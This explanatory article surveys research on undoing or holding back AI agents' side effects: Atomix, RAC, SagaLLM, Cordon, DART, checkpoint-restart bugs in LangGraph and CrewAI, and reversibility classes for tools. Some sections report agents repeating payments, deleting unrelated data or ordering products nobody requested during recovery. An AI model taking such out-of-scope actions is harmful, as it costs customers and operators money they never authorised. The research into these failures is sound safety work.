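Holding actions back also suits agents that try several plans in parallel and keep the best one, because under an undo approach the rejected plans have already acted. In a simulation from *Atomix* with 16 parallel plans in each of 200 trials, a saga left behind 3,000 emails from rejected plans. Holding the emails until the system had chosen a plan left none.

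The systems that followed GoEx differ in which actions they undo and which they hold back. SagaLLM and STRATUS (both 2025) and Robust Agent Compensation (May 2026) act first and compensate afterward. Atomix (February 2026) lets reversible actions go out at once and holds the irreversible ones. Cordon (June 2026) holds everything that leaves the operator's own machine. Tests of these approaches are recent. None of the 27 works with a rollback mechanism in the survey by Ding and colleagues reported how often recovery succeeded or how much overhead it added.

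### How Atomix settles a task

Atomix sits between the agent and its tools. For each tool, a developer writes a short adapter that names the things the tool touches, such as a particular order, and puts its effect into a class. The class determines what happens when the agent calls the tool:

- A **bufferable** effect, such as a change to a local file, waits in a private area and takes effect at the end.
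- A **reversible** effect, such as a booking that can be cancelled, happens at once, and Atomix notes how to compensate for it. A cancellation fee doesn't change the class.
- An **irreversible** effect, such as an email, doesn't happen yet. Atomix keeps the call and gives the agent a reply saying that it is queued.

In the teapot order, the agent would immediately reserve the teapot, charge the card and order the cups. Its request to email the customer would get the "queued" reply.

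The software that runs the agent then seals the transaction, so no further reads or actions can join it. If a late one arrives, Atomix aborts the whole transaction. Sealing is necessary because an email is safe to send only when no later step of the same task can fail, and without a seal Atomix can't determine which step is last. After sealing, Atomix waits until earlier work on the same order or stock record has finished. It also checks that nothing the agent read has changed since, and runs any checks the operator has added.

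If all this succeeds, the transaction commits. The email goes out, and Atomix accepts the reservation, the charge and the order as final. If the supplier refuses the cups, the transaction aborts. Atomix discards the unsent email, then refunds the charge and releases the teapot, as a saga would.

### The email test

*Atomix* tested the holding mechanism with emails that should never go out, using a real mail and notification endpoint that kept a permanent record. The experiment aborted tasks for five reasons: a tool failed, a parallel plan won, data changed after the agent had read it, a final check refused the transaction, or a step timed out. Each reason had 100 trials, so 500 emails should have stayed unsent.

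| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 | When it sent them |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 500 | In all five situations |
| Saga | 400 | In all except a refusal by the final check |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong class | 300 | Losing plan, changed data, timeout |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 | Tool failure, timeout |
| Atomix | 0 | Never |
| Two older ways of holding back | 0 | Never |

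The older methods were try-confirm-cancel and a combination of locks and a log, each with custom code for the email tool. Every method also delivered all 500 emails in a matching set that should have been sent, so none reached zero by blocking everything.

In each situation a method sent either all 100 emails or none, so the saga's 80 percent means that it failed in four situations out of five, not that a saga would leak that often in practice. If nine out of ten aborted tasks in some company came from the final check and the rest from the other causes, the same saga would leak in 10 percent of them.

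The zero also applies only to emails that Atomix had classified before they were sent. If a provider acts before the adapter has recorded the call, Atomix logs the result as residue and leaves it out of the count. A single wrong label produced the 300 in the table. Whether anyone can reliably assign the labels beforehand is a separate question. Resource labels matter too. When the developers made them too narrow, so that two agents appeared to be working on different things, 66 of 200 trials ended with conflicting changes.

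### The fault test

The second test measured whether an agent could finish its work while its tools kept failing. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, handled 30 customer-service tasks from the retail part of tau-bench, which simulates customers and orders. Each tool call had a 30 percent chance of a fault, such as a lost reply or a duplicate delivery. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent finished it without leaving duplicates or unresolved effects.

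Atomix completed 57 percent of tasks, while six other methods completed between 0 and 7 percent. Checkpoint and replay, which restores the agent's saved state and runs the steps again, completed 53 percent, one task out of 30 fewer than Atomix. In a longer comparison with 114 trials and a lower fault rate, Atomix completed 59 percent and checkpoint and replay completed 54 percent. Both comparisons between the two were statistical ties. With no faults, the same agent completed 6 of 10 tasks, so both methods came close to its success rate without faults.

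A fault rate of 30 percent is very high. In a task with ten tool calls, the chance of getting through without a fault is

$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$$

so nearly every run tested the repair machinery. This result says little about holding back. Try-confirm-cancel, which had stopped every invalid email, managed 3 percent here, while checkpoint and replay did well because the simulated calls could mostly be repeated without harm. The difference shows up in another simulation, in which four agents worked on two disputed orders and each had to send an irreversible confirmation at the end. At a fault rate of 30 percent, Atomix had clean runs 65 percent of the time and checkpoint and replay 25 percent. Three other methods, including try-confirm-cancel, reached 62 or 63, so Atomix was not alone at the top.

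The timing of the faults matters about as much as their number. With independent faults at 10 percent, Atomix succeeded in 73 percent of the tau-bench tasks and an agent with no protection in 27 percent. When the developers grouped the faults into bursts of three, at an overall rate of about 12 percent, Atomix succeeded in 67 percent, the unprotected agent in 60 percent and the saga in 43 percent. Real outages tend to come in bursts. The sample is only 30 tasks, but Atomix's lead over the unprotected agent shrank from 46 points to 7 when the faults clustered, so the size of that lead shouldn't be assumed to hold at a real company.

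*Atomix* also describes a limit of its design. If a transaction contains two irreversible actions, Atomix has to release them one after the other. If the first succeeds and the second keeps failing, Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops with the task half-completed and records which actions went out and which didn't.

Atomix also does not check whether an action makes sense. In a test with 22 invalid actions, it committed all 22 on its own and none after the developers added a check that recognised them. It would have committed the charges made by the shop's faulty agent, since the agent's 120 tasks ran without a technical fault and every charge was ready to commit. The prototype runs in a single process on one machine, and the developers compared it with their own small versions of rival methods, not with the commercial products that use the same ideas.

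### Compensation from a log

By contrast, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, propose compensating for an agent's actions after they happen. They observe that a developer can't write a saga in advance for an agent that chooses its steps as it goes. They also don't trust the model to clean up after itself, since models get confused by a long history of failures and retries. RAC therefore assigns the cleanup to ordinary software that watches the tool calls.

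RAC logs every call with its inputs, its result and whether it finished. When a call fails, RAC first retries it if the fault looks temporary. If that doesn't help, RAC prompts a model to suggest another tool that could do the same job. If that fails too, RAC runs a compensating tool for each completed call in the log, in reverse order, and updates the agent's context with a summary of what happened. The agent can then choose its next step without working out the cleanup.

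To find the compensating tool, RAC looks in three places:

1. The settings that the developer supplied with the agent, for instance that "cancel flight" undoes "book flight".
2. The tool's own description. RAC adds a field for this to the Model Context Protocol, a common format in which services describe their tools to agents, so the maker of a tool can name its counterpart once for everybody.
3. A language model, which RAC asks to pick a counterpart from the available tools.

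The rollback system also has to find the inputs, such as the confirmation number that the airline returned. If nobody has specified where to look, a model picks the inputs too. Most of the published tests let a model make these choices throughout, so the rollback was only as reliable as the model's choice of tool.

The main rival in those tests was *SagaLLM* (2025), by Chang and Geng, which also pairs each operation with a compensating transaction but relies much more on a language model. As Perera and colleagues describe it, the model writes a complete plan, turns it into a program with compensations built in, and replans when something unexpected happens. This can be efficient when the first plan is right, but when it isn't, the system may undo good work to start again. In one task with a machine that had broken down for good, SagaLLM, running without its usual limits, went through ten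 rounds of planning, used 5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for) and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. These only used computing time in the simulation, but with real companies each would be a cancellation or a refund.

Perera and colleagues report that RAC is 1.5 to 8 times better, or more, in time and tokens than recovery led by a model. Some gaps are far larger, as in one planning task where SagaLLM took 646 seconds and 250,000 tokens and RAC took 15 seconds and 10,000 tokens. But a plain agent with no recovery system finished the same task in 17 seconds with 11,000 tokens. Across the five planning tasks where the instructions described the possible failures, the plain agent succeeded every time and used fewer tokens than RAC in three. RAC does save time and tokens, but mostly compared with SagaLLM's planning. The published SagaLLM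 code also didn't run, and a request to its developers for help got no answer, so Perera and colleagues repaired it themselves. A working original might have done better.

RAC's advantage over a plain agent appears when the instructions don't mention the failure. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded on each of three such tasks, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2025, and then with GPT-5.4, a newer and stronger OpenAI model.

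| Task | Plain agent | Agent told to undo failures | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down for a while | 0, then 0 | 3, then 3 | 1, then 1 | 3, then 3 |
| Machines break down for good | 0, then 3 | 0, then 3 | 2, then 0 | 3, then 3 |
| Third of three flight bookings fails | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 2, then 0 |

The last row tests undoing most directly, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings when the third proves impossible. RAC did this twice with the weaker model and never with the stronger one, a drop that Perera and colleagues attribute to hallucination. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, but they do show that putting the rollback into ordinary software didn't make it dependable, at least while a model was still choosing the compensating tools.

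If RAC finds no compensating tool, it treats the original tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues justify this with the example of printing text, which has no "unprint" tool. Raising an alarm every time an agent printed something would disrupt ordinary work. But irreversible actions also lack a compensating tool. Suppose the shop's agent emails the customer that the cups are coming, and then the supplier refuses. RAC finds no tool for unsending an email, so it treats the email as harmless and compensates for the rest. The rollback looks complete, although the customer is still expecting cups. Atomix marks such an effect as unresolved and reports it to the operator, which is the better default for an agent that deals with customers. Perera and colleagues leave alternatives, such as asking the user, to later work.

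### What an undo log can't know

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured another weakness of a log of requests. The study ran each task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with the service's reply lost after the action had taken effect. Two small open models completed 84 percent of the normal runs. Of the tasks they could complete normally, they got only 47 percent right when the reply was lost.

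One of the three recovery methods in the study kept a local journal of the changes the agent had requested, but it couldn't query the service and had no registered undo actions. It recovered 43.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 42.8 percent for retrying. The journal held only the agent's requests, so without querying the service the method couldn't determine which of them had taken effect. Sah and colleagues restricted the method on purpose and warn that the result doesn't show how well undo journals with more access would work.

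Undo is more reliable when the operator owns what the agent changes. STRATUS, a 2025 system developed partly by IBM researchers, uses several agents to repair faults in cloud services. Under its rule of transactional no-regression, a repair attempt may not leave the service worse than before, and the system undoes any attempt that does. Much of what such an agent changes, like the number of running copies or a configuration setting, has an earlier value that the operator can restore. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud software, classifies STRATUS as a rollback mechanism for agents. It adds that the evidence for such safeguards comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, and it found only one study of agent applications in production.

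### Cordon's outbox

When the agent edits or deletes the operator's files, Cordon puts the changes in a shadow copy that only the agent can see. When the agent tries to send a message or call another company's service, Cordon puts the action into an outbox, along with its destination, its contents, an idempotency key and a record of the earlier results it was based on. At the end of the task, Cordon checks the whole chain against its rules. It then either moves the files into place and releases the actions in the outbox, or discards both.

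The shadow copy makes file changes very easy to undo. In 15 trials with scripted failures, Cordon's rollback took a median of 4 milliseconds, left no differences and let the task continue every time. Two common Git commands for discarding changes left a median of 73 differences, mostly because Git doesn't track new files until someone adds them, and the task could not continue in any trial. Adding a cleanup command let the task continue in 12 of the 15 trials.

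*Cordon* reports a test of outward actions using 45 risky workflows, such as passing a secret into a message through a summary, or deleting many files with a routine cleanup command. An agent without protection carried out the harmful action in all 45. Existing kinds of defence stopped 14 beforehand, noticed 5 more only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

The 14 is a total across nine kinds of defence, such as prompt filters, sandboxes and output scanners. The developers built a stand-in for each kind and gave each one five workflows. The total therefore doesn't show how well several defences would work together, and a company that combines them might do better. The workflows covered the kinds of violation that Cordon's rules were written to catch. Cordon's perfect score shows that the mechanism works as designed on those cases, but an attack or a mistake of another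 kind could still get through.

Cordon did not lower the agent's scores on subsets of two standard benchmarks of ordinary tasks. On tau-bench, the agent scored 90.0 percent with Cordon and 87.5 percent without it. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, it scored 100 percent both ways. These figures matter as much as the 45, because a system that blocked every action would also stop every harmful one.

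Cordon could have caught the shop's wrong charges if a rule described them, for example that a customer may not pay twice for one order. But Cordon checks one task at a time, and a support agent normally handles one customer per task. A limit on deletions per task would have stopped an agent that deleted 45 records in one task, but not 45 conversations with one deletion each.

### What holding back costs

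Atomix adds about 8 microseconds per step, which is negligible beside a tool call that takes between 50 milliseconds and 10 seconds. Requiring a person to approve risky actions in Cordon added more time, raising the average task across the 45 workflows from 26 seconds to 31. The approvals seem to have taken only about 12 seconds per task, and a manager who is in a meeting will take longer. When Cordon rejected the risky actions instead, tasks got slightly faster because the agent stopped earlier and made fewer calls to the model.

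A less obvious drawback of holding actions back is that the agent gets a placeholder reply instead of a real one. This hardly matters for an email, but the placeholder is useless when the agent needs the answer for its next step. Atomix avoids the problem for reversible actions by running them at once, but neither running at once nor holding back works for an order that can't be cancelled and whose answer the agent needs. The agent may also misread the placeholder. If it takes "queued" to mean "sent" and tells the customer in a chat that a confirmation is on its way, an abort a minute later makes that untrue.

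Atomix needs about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with about 50 for try-confirm-cancel, or roughly 340 lines against 1,000 for the 20 tools in the prototype. The line count doesn't include the work of deciding what a tool touches and whether its effect can be undone, which takes longer than writing the code. Atomix and Cordon also protect only the calls that pass through them, so an agent that can reach the mail provider some other way has no protection there.

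Finally, a check at the moment of release can stop good actions. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) describes an agent that plans to publish a copy of a dataset after reading that the copy has passed its tests. While the action waits, an auditor adds a note to the record, which changes its version number. A check that only compares version numbers blocks the action, although the data are as good as before. A failed test would also change the version number, and then the block would be right. To tell the two cases apart, the check has to look at whether the data still pass. Atomix compares version numbers and retries the task after a mismatch, which is safe but repeats work.

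These costs can be set against what an undo would leave behind. Let $h$ be the average cost of holding one action, including good actions that the check wrongly stops. Let $p$ be the share of actions that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong actions that the check catches, and $r$ the loss that remains even after a mistake has been found and undone. Holding pays when

$$h < p \times d \times r$$

Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that 2 percent of the shop's charges are wrong, the check catches 80 percent of those, and a refund still leaves a loss of 1 euro. Holding a charge is then worth at most $0.02 \times 0.8 \times 1$ euros, or 1.6 cents. Suppose also that one email in a thousand sends a customer's private details to a stranger, at an unrecoverable cost of 500 euros. Holding an email is worth up to $0.001 \times 0.8 \times 500$ euros, or 40 cents. On these figures, the shop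 should send most charges at once and hold most emails, which is roughly how Atomix divides them.

The calculation for charges assumes that somebody notices the wrong charge. If nobody does, the customer loses the full 40 euros, and the value of holding the charge back rises from 1.6 cents to 64 cents. The case for undoing is therefore weaker the less a business reviews what its agents did, and it is weakest in a business that bought the agent to avoid that review.

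### What the simulations leave out

Compensations are easier in all these experiments than in real life. A simulated refund usually arrives immediately and in full, whereas banks' rules allow delays and refusals. The tests that injected failing compensations made them fail at random, but a recipient who has spent the money will refuse every time. The simulations also don't include people who read an email and cancel an account because of it. These simplifications make systems that act first and undo later look better than they would in practice.

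The design of these tests also somewhat favors holding actions back. In the email test, the experimenters aborted the task themselves, so the problem with the email always came to light while the task was still open. In Cordon's test, the final check had rules for the violations it was meant to catch. Neither test included a mistake that looks correct until a customer complains.

Mraz and colleagues want outside services to offer interfaces that let an agent's software stage a change, check it, and then confirm or revert it. Card payments already allow this, and a shop that captures them in the evening has hours to find a mistake, instead of the seconds or minutes that a task lasts.

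The shop needed that much time because its agent finished each task within a few minutes, and the developers noticed the fault only after 40 minutes. By then, Atomix and Cordon would have committed the early tasks and released their emails, unless a rule had caught them. RAC, like a saga, would have had no failure to trigger a rollback.

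## Experiments that restart an agent from a saved state

Restarting a crashed agent from a checkpoint can add side effects, because the agent may repeat actions that are missing from its restored state.

The clearest case is the 500-dollar transfer to Bob that became 1,000 dollars. Zheng and colleagues tested it with a simulated bank and Claude Code, running Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B instead of Claude. The checkpoint came after the agent had verified the payment and before it sent the money. All ten restarts led to a second transfer, while ten runs without a restart produced no duplicates, so the restart was the cause.

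There were only ten runs, but all of them led to a duplicate, so the true rate for this set-up is probably above 74 percent. At 74 percent, ten duplicates in a row would happen only about once in twenty attempts ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). Other models and prompts may do better. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* cites a study by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents changed the identifier in 29 of 66 recoveries, or 44 percent.

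Zheng and colleagues also found that a restart can make a one-time approval usable again, unless the receiving service keeps its own record of used approvals.

### Saving before the action or after it

Changing when the framework saves doesn't solve the problem. If the agent pays a bill before the framework saves, a crash in between leads to a second payment. If the framework records the bill as paid before the agent pays it, a crash in between leaves it unpaid. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows of payments, messages and resource changes, and made each one fail between the action and the save. Of these, 90 went wrong when the agent acted first and 93 when the framework saved first.

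Those figures are for crashes that land in the gap, which is usually short. To measure how often restarts go wrong in ordinary work, Wu and colleagues made 1,735 runs of benchmark tasks across five frameworks and restored a random checkpoint in each run. In 2.3 percent of runs, the restored agent had lost the record of an outside action. Most of the tasks involved only local files, databases or simulated environments, so a support agent that ends nearly every task with an email or a refund would probably lose such records more often.

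Repeating the steps after the checkpoint also led to a materially different result in about two thirds of the runs. A restarted agent may therefore take a different action while the first remains in effect, such as placing a second order for another product.

Agents also repeat actions without any restart. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* replayed recorded runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which agents write short programs that perform several actions. When a program failed halfway, the agent rewrote it and ran it again. In 30 of 143 such cases, the new attempt did harm that remained at the end of the run. Weighted to represent the whole collection, the rate is about 25 percent, with a margin from 16 to 34. Twenty of the 30 duplicated an earlier action, four deleted something unrelated to the task, and six did something new and wrong, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for.

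These agents still had their memory, so they could normally see the code they had just run. That makes the result more worrying than if they had lost their records. But most of the models were old or small, and only 9 of the 200 runs in the original sample used models from 2026.

### Complaints about 12 frameworks

Zheng and colleagues collected at least 45 reports of repeated or leftover side effects in 12 agent frameworks and tools. CrewAI users reported runs that started twice and emails that were sent again. Users of n8n, which automates workflows, reported repeated charges after a retry, and users of the coding agent OpenHands reported repeated commits. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed that steps run again when execution resumes and acknowledged that this was hard to fix in the existing architecture. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

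The counts can't rank the products, because a popular framework with an active forum gets more complaints. Some of the reports also describe problems unrelated to checkpoints, such as Claude Code running a tool twice after a user approved it.

### What "resume" promises

Frameworks differ on whether finished work runs again when an agent resumes. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) compared the documentation of several frameworks with their behavior and listed the properties that a trustworthy resume should have. The main one here is that an outside action happens at most once, however often the run pauses, crashes or resumes. The action may happen again on a new branch if a person deliberately goes back and takes a different path. Khan also requires that a run can eventually finish, because otherwise a framework that refused every resume would pass.

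The main tests used no language models. Khan wrote small programs whose steps had countable effects, interrupted the programs, and compared the count with a ledger outside the framework. The crash tests give the same result every time with the same software versions.

| Framework | Documented treatment of finished work | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Successful steps don't run again | True after a pause; finished steps ran again after a crash |
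| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Finished work doesn't run again | A finished step ran again after a crash |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | With one way of pausing, code before the pause runs again | As documented; a two-step design repeated nothing |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | A run can stop and resume | Could not resume after a crash inside a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | The developer stores the state | Restoring the same state twice repeated nothing |

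In LangGraph, Khan killed the process just after the framework had saved a finished step's result, then resumed in a new process, and the step ran again. Khan also killed a two-step program after each of its five saves. Finished work ran again every time except after the last save, when the program was complete.

The CrewAI result is harder for an operator to notice. Khan tested Flows, in which the developer's code determines the steps. The first step finished, CrewAI saved a checkpoint, and the second step failed. After the restore, both steps ran, although CrewAI promises in its documentation to restart "without re-running completed work." The program's final total was still correct because CrewAI had rebuilt it from the starting values, so the repeat appeared only in the outside ledger. If the first step charges a card, the customer pays twice while the program's records show one payment.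 CrewAI makes its strongest promise about Crews, its teams of agents, which Khan has not yet tested.

Pydantic-graph repeated nothing, but only because it could not restore the file it had saved. A crash between two steps caused no trouble, but long-running agents spend most of their time inside steps, so crashes will usually happen there.

### One approval and sixteen actions

Frameworks often pause a run so that a person can approve a payment. If a network fault delivers the shop manager's approval to two server processes, LangGraph ignores the duplicate as long as one process finishes before the other begins. But when Khan started two processes at the same time, both carried out the approved action in all ten repetitions.

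Running more processes led to more duplicate actions. Khan ran 400 trials with between 2 and 16 processes, started up to 25 milliseconds apart. The 400 approvals should have led to 400 actions but led to 2,628. When 16 processes started together, they performed the action 16 times in every trial, on both databases that Khan tried.

The duplicates occur because LangGraph doesn't reliably record an approval as used until the approved step has finished. Any process that arrives before then finds the approval still open. When the step took two seconds, four processes all acted even when their arrivals were spread over one second. A payment request can easily take that long. The duplicates also occurred when the two processes ran on different machines.

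LangGraph had a related fault. When someone went back to an approval and changed the answer, LangGraph reused the first answer and repeated the action with the old value. A manager who returned to correct an amount could therefore trigger a second payment of the wrong amount. Khan reproduced the fault with two Claude models in all 80 live runs.

### The repair, and how long the results will hold

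Khan's fix for simultaneous resumes, part of a package called REMIT, makes each process claim the approval in the shared database before continuing. The database accepts only one claim. Khan's first version made the claim when LangGraph saved the person's answer, so the losing process was refused only after it had acted. The working version makes the claim when a process loads the paused run. In all ten trials on each database, one process acted and REMIT refused the other. The result was the same with processes on two machines.

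REMIT leaves this protection off by default. LangGraph loads a paused run the same way whether a program is resuming it or only inspecting it, so a monitoring screen could use up the claim and block the real approval. Developers who turn the protection on have to mark the loads that are only inspections. Khan also repaired the stale answers but demonstrated no repair for the steps that LangGraph and CrewAI repeat after a crash.

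DBOS, a different kind of software that records each step's result in a database, handled that case and passed every test Khan ran on it. When Khan killed the process after a finished step, a new process read the saved result instead of repeating the step. DBOS took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to respond to an approval, a delay that could matter in a chat but would hardly matter for a refund that takes days to arrive.

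A few runs of these tests are enough to show that a fault exists and what triggers it, but the tests don't measure how often real agents crash at a bad moment. The results are for particular releases, current in July 2026. Khan found the stale-answer fault in all five LangGraph releases tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9, and the CrewAI fault in every tested release that had the restore function. But two other LangGraph faults that appeared in 1.1 releases were gone by 1.2.9, and pydantic-graph's 2.x versions no longer have the saving feature. Later versions may behave differently, so the tests are worth rerunning on them, and the crash cases need no paid model.

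### What a rewind hides from the model

Some frameworks let a user deliberately return a session to an earlier state. According to Google's *Rewind sessions for agents*, the rewind function in the company's Agent Development Kit cancels a chosen request and everything after it. If a customer made requests A, B and C, rewinding to before B restores the session's data and files to their state after A. Rewinding does not change data shared between sessions, and the developer has to restore any outside systems. Anthropic similarly excludes remote and network files from the file rewind in its developer toolkit.

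Google's framework keeps requests B and C in its log but leaves them out of what it sends to the model, which "effectively forgets" them. If B charged a card and the customer asks for the same thing again, the model's input won't show the first charge. The log still has the record, so a developer could have the harness check it before every payment.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the earlier attempt. It restores the agent's files and conversation to a chosen checkpoint and reads the results of tool calls made before that point from its log, so those calls don't happen again. Calls made after the checkpoint can. The agent also writes itself a note about what went wrong, which may mention a charge, but nothing makes the agent include it. AgentRewind improved success on 82 engineering tasks compared with carrying on or starting over, but those tasks measure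 whether the work was finished, not whether payments were duplicated.

### Returning the recorded answer

Zheng and colleagues propose protecting the later calls too, with a design called ACRFence that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restart, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. If only details such as the reference number or the time had changed, ACRFence would return the recorded answer without carrying out the call. If the recipient had changed, it would block the call, show the agent the log and require the agent to open a new branch explicitly. Bob would get 500 dollars, and the bank's original confirmation would be returned to the agent.

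The ACRFence paper tests the problem but doesn't implement the remedy. The risky part is comparing calls, since a customer may be owed two refunds of the same amount and the second could be mistaken for a repeat. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* shows some of the difficulty with a simpler method that compares the contents of calls without a model. This method would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, but it would also have flagged about 250 actions that tasks required, such as putting a product back into a cart that the agent had emptied. A model might judge such cases better, but no one has measured how often ACRFence's model would.

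### Restarting after others have used the result

Avoiding repeats isn't always enough. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads three people's calendars, proposes meeting times, then picks one and sends invitations. The calendar data later turn out to be out of date. The framework can restore the first step and run it again, but the new list may not contain the time in the invitations. In that case, the restart works technically, but three people still have an appointment based on the outdated calendars.

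Before restoring anything, DART identifies the part of the task that failed and looks for the latest checkpoint belonging to that part. It rejects a checkpoint if a later step that has finished already used the result, or if restoring it would mean going back past an action that the developer has marked as impossible to roll back. If no checkpoint passes, DART reruns the whole task.

Yang and colleagues tested DART on navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks. When later work had to be preserved, restarting the failed part from its beginning failed in all three, while DART succeeded in all three. In the scheduling task, DART repeated one action instead of the 29 that a full rerun needed. A version based on LangGraph's own checkpoints succeeded at navigation but failed at scheduling. In a separate audit of 47 recoveries, DART allowed 35 and blocked 12, and Yang and colleagues judged all 47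 decisions correct. With only 35 allowed restarts, a true error rate of up to about 8 percent would still be compatible with this result.

The full rerun is a weak fallback for an agent that deals with outsiders. A rerun of the calendar task would send three more invitations unless something else blocked them, although Yang and colleagues call the full rerun always safe. For such a task, stopping and letting a person write to the participants would be better.

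DART also works only if the failure is visible, such as an error or a timeout, and if developers have described in advance what each part of the task passes on and which effects rule out a restart. When an agent makes up its steps as it goes, there is no such description to check.

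## Tests of whether irreversible actions can be recognised beforehand

DART and Atomix both rely on someone knowing in advance which actions are irreversible. In the Atomix email test, a single wrong label released 300 invalid emails.

A tool's name isn't enough to tell whether an action can be undone. For example, whether an S3 delete request is final depends on the versioning setting and on whether the request names a version. A database tool can read one row or erase a table, depending on the query the agent passes to it. Timing also matters, because a post withdrawn before anyone opens it has almost no lasting effect, but an hour later its readers already know what it contained.

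### Five classes of action

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort tool calls into five classes by what the operator can do afterwards. They applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol servers.

| Class | What is possible afterwards | Example | Suggested rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing needs undoing | Look up an order | Act alone | 333 |
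| R1, restorable | Exact restoration | Edit a private draft that has a saved copy | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | An acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Charge a card | Ask, or spend from an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery that needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Place an order that only the supplier's staff can cancel | Ask every time | 39 |
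| R4, irreversible | Neither recall nor compensation | Email a customer | Never act alone | 115 |

An operator can restore an earlier state exactly only if they have a full record of it, can write it back without anyone else's help, and know that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A database meets these conditions when it aborts a transaction. A log of a shop's charges to its customers meets only the first condition.

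Each tool starts in the class of its worst possible effect, and rules about its arguments can lower that class. A query tool might drop to R0 for a few simple forms of query. Waghmare and Sufi warn that checking for SELECT, which normally begins a read-only query, is not enough, because the query can call a function that changes data. An unclassified tool counts as R4. For actions other than disclosures, an operator can also lower the class to R1 by saving the old state first, but the software must confirm that the copy exists before the call goes ahead.

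Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 are in R4 and only 31 in R1. These counts don't reflect usage, and agents may use a few tools far more than the rest. Some tools also look safer than they are, because the class depends only on whether the change itself can be reversed, not on any notification it sends as a by-product. Cancelling an order might therefore count as R2 even if it automatically emails the customer.

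### The hints that tools carry

Many tools already come with labels. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a server can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a repeat with the same arguments is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. A tool without hints is assumed to write, to be possibly destructive, to be unsafe to repeat and to deal with outside parties. This default is sensible, but software that uses the tools doesn't always follow it.

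None of the hints covers whether an undo exists, who may carry it out, or how long it remains available. Waghmare and Sufi measured the effect of this omission by translating the hints into their classes. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 received a different class from the hints, stricter for 85 and laxer for 33. If an agent had to ask before using any tool in R2 or above, relying on the hints would make it ask about 41 tools that Waghmare and Sufi consider safe enough to run without asking, and fail to ask about 20 that they think require it. Ten tools that they class as irreversible carried the read-only hint.

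A more basic weakness of hints is that the tool's maker writes them. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so the protocol requires software to distrust hints from unknown servers. Even an accurate hint describes only one tool, so it can't identify a dangerous combination like the one in Cordon's example of the leaked access key. A tool that searches email becomes risky once the agent can also read text written by strangers and send messages out.

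### Undo after a colleague has made changes

Waghmare and Sufi also tested some of the undo methods that their classes assume. In the file tests, an agent edited a text file, a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards, and the test program then tried to remove the agent's edit. The program compared three methods on four versions of the file that differed only in text encoding.

| What the colleague did | Restore the old copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge the changes |
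|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Edited another paragraph | Erased the colleague's work | Stopped and left the file alone | Removed only the agent's edit |
| Edited the same line | Erased the colleague's work | Stopped and left the file alone | Stopped and left the file alone |

All four versions gave the same results. Restoring the old copy fails the soundness test for compensations because it leaves the original file $S$ instead of $D(S)$, the original with the colleague's edit.

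In a Git test, an agent made a commit (a saved set of changes) and a colleague added another on top. The usual undo command, which steps back by one commit, removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. In a database test, an agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but destroyed the colleague's row. A check that only compared the database before and after would have shown a perfect recovery.

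Another database test shows how to avoid this. The test program saved a row's old value before the agent changed it, and the undo restored that value only if the row still held what the agent had written. The undo worked when a colleague had changed a different row. When a colleague had changed the same row, it left the newer value in place.

These small, hand-picked cases, in which one edit follows another, show that the failures exist but not how common they are. They are evidence against the claim in *Revisable by Design* that a task's reversibility is a property of its tools and is known before the task begins. Each test used the same Git command, and whether the undo worked depended on what someone else did next. Labelling an action reversible or irreversible beforehand is therefore a prediction, which becomes less reliable the longer other people can change the shared file or record.

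### What labels drafted by their own authors can establish

Waghmare and Sufi drafted their labels with the help of AI. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools, classified 148 and left two undecided for lack of evidence. Sufi's classes matched the draft for 75 tools, were stricter for 67 and laxer for six. For 139 of the 148 tools, Sufi approved a rating suggested by AI as part of a batch.

Most of the disagreements fall in the middle of the scale. Sufi's ratings matched 58 of the 68 draft labels in R0 and R4, but only 17 of the 80 in between. Of the 31 tools that the draft called restorable (R1), Sufi kept one in that class. The sample deliberately included many tools from the rare middle classes. Weighting by the number of tools in each class would raise agreement to about 74 percent, mostly because of tools that only read. An operator who lets an agent act freely on anything restorable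 depends on R1, the least settled class.

The software also passed all 738 checks of its own rules, but the expected answers came from those same rules, so a wrong label would also pass. The checks show only that the program applies the labels consistently.

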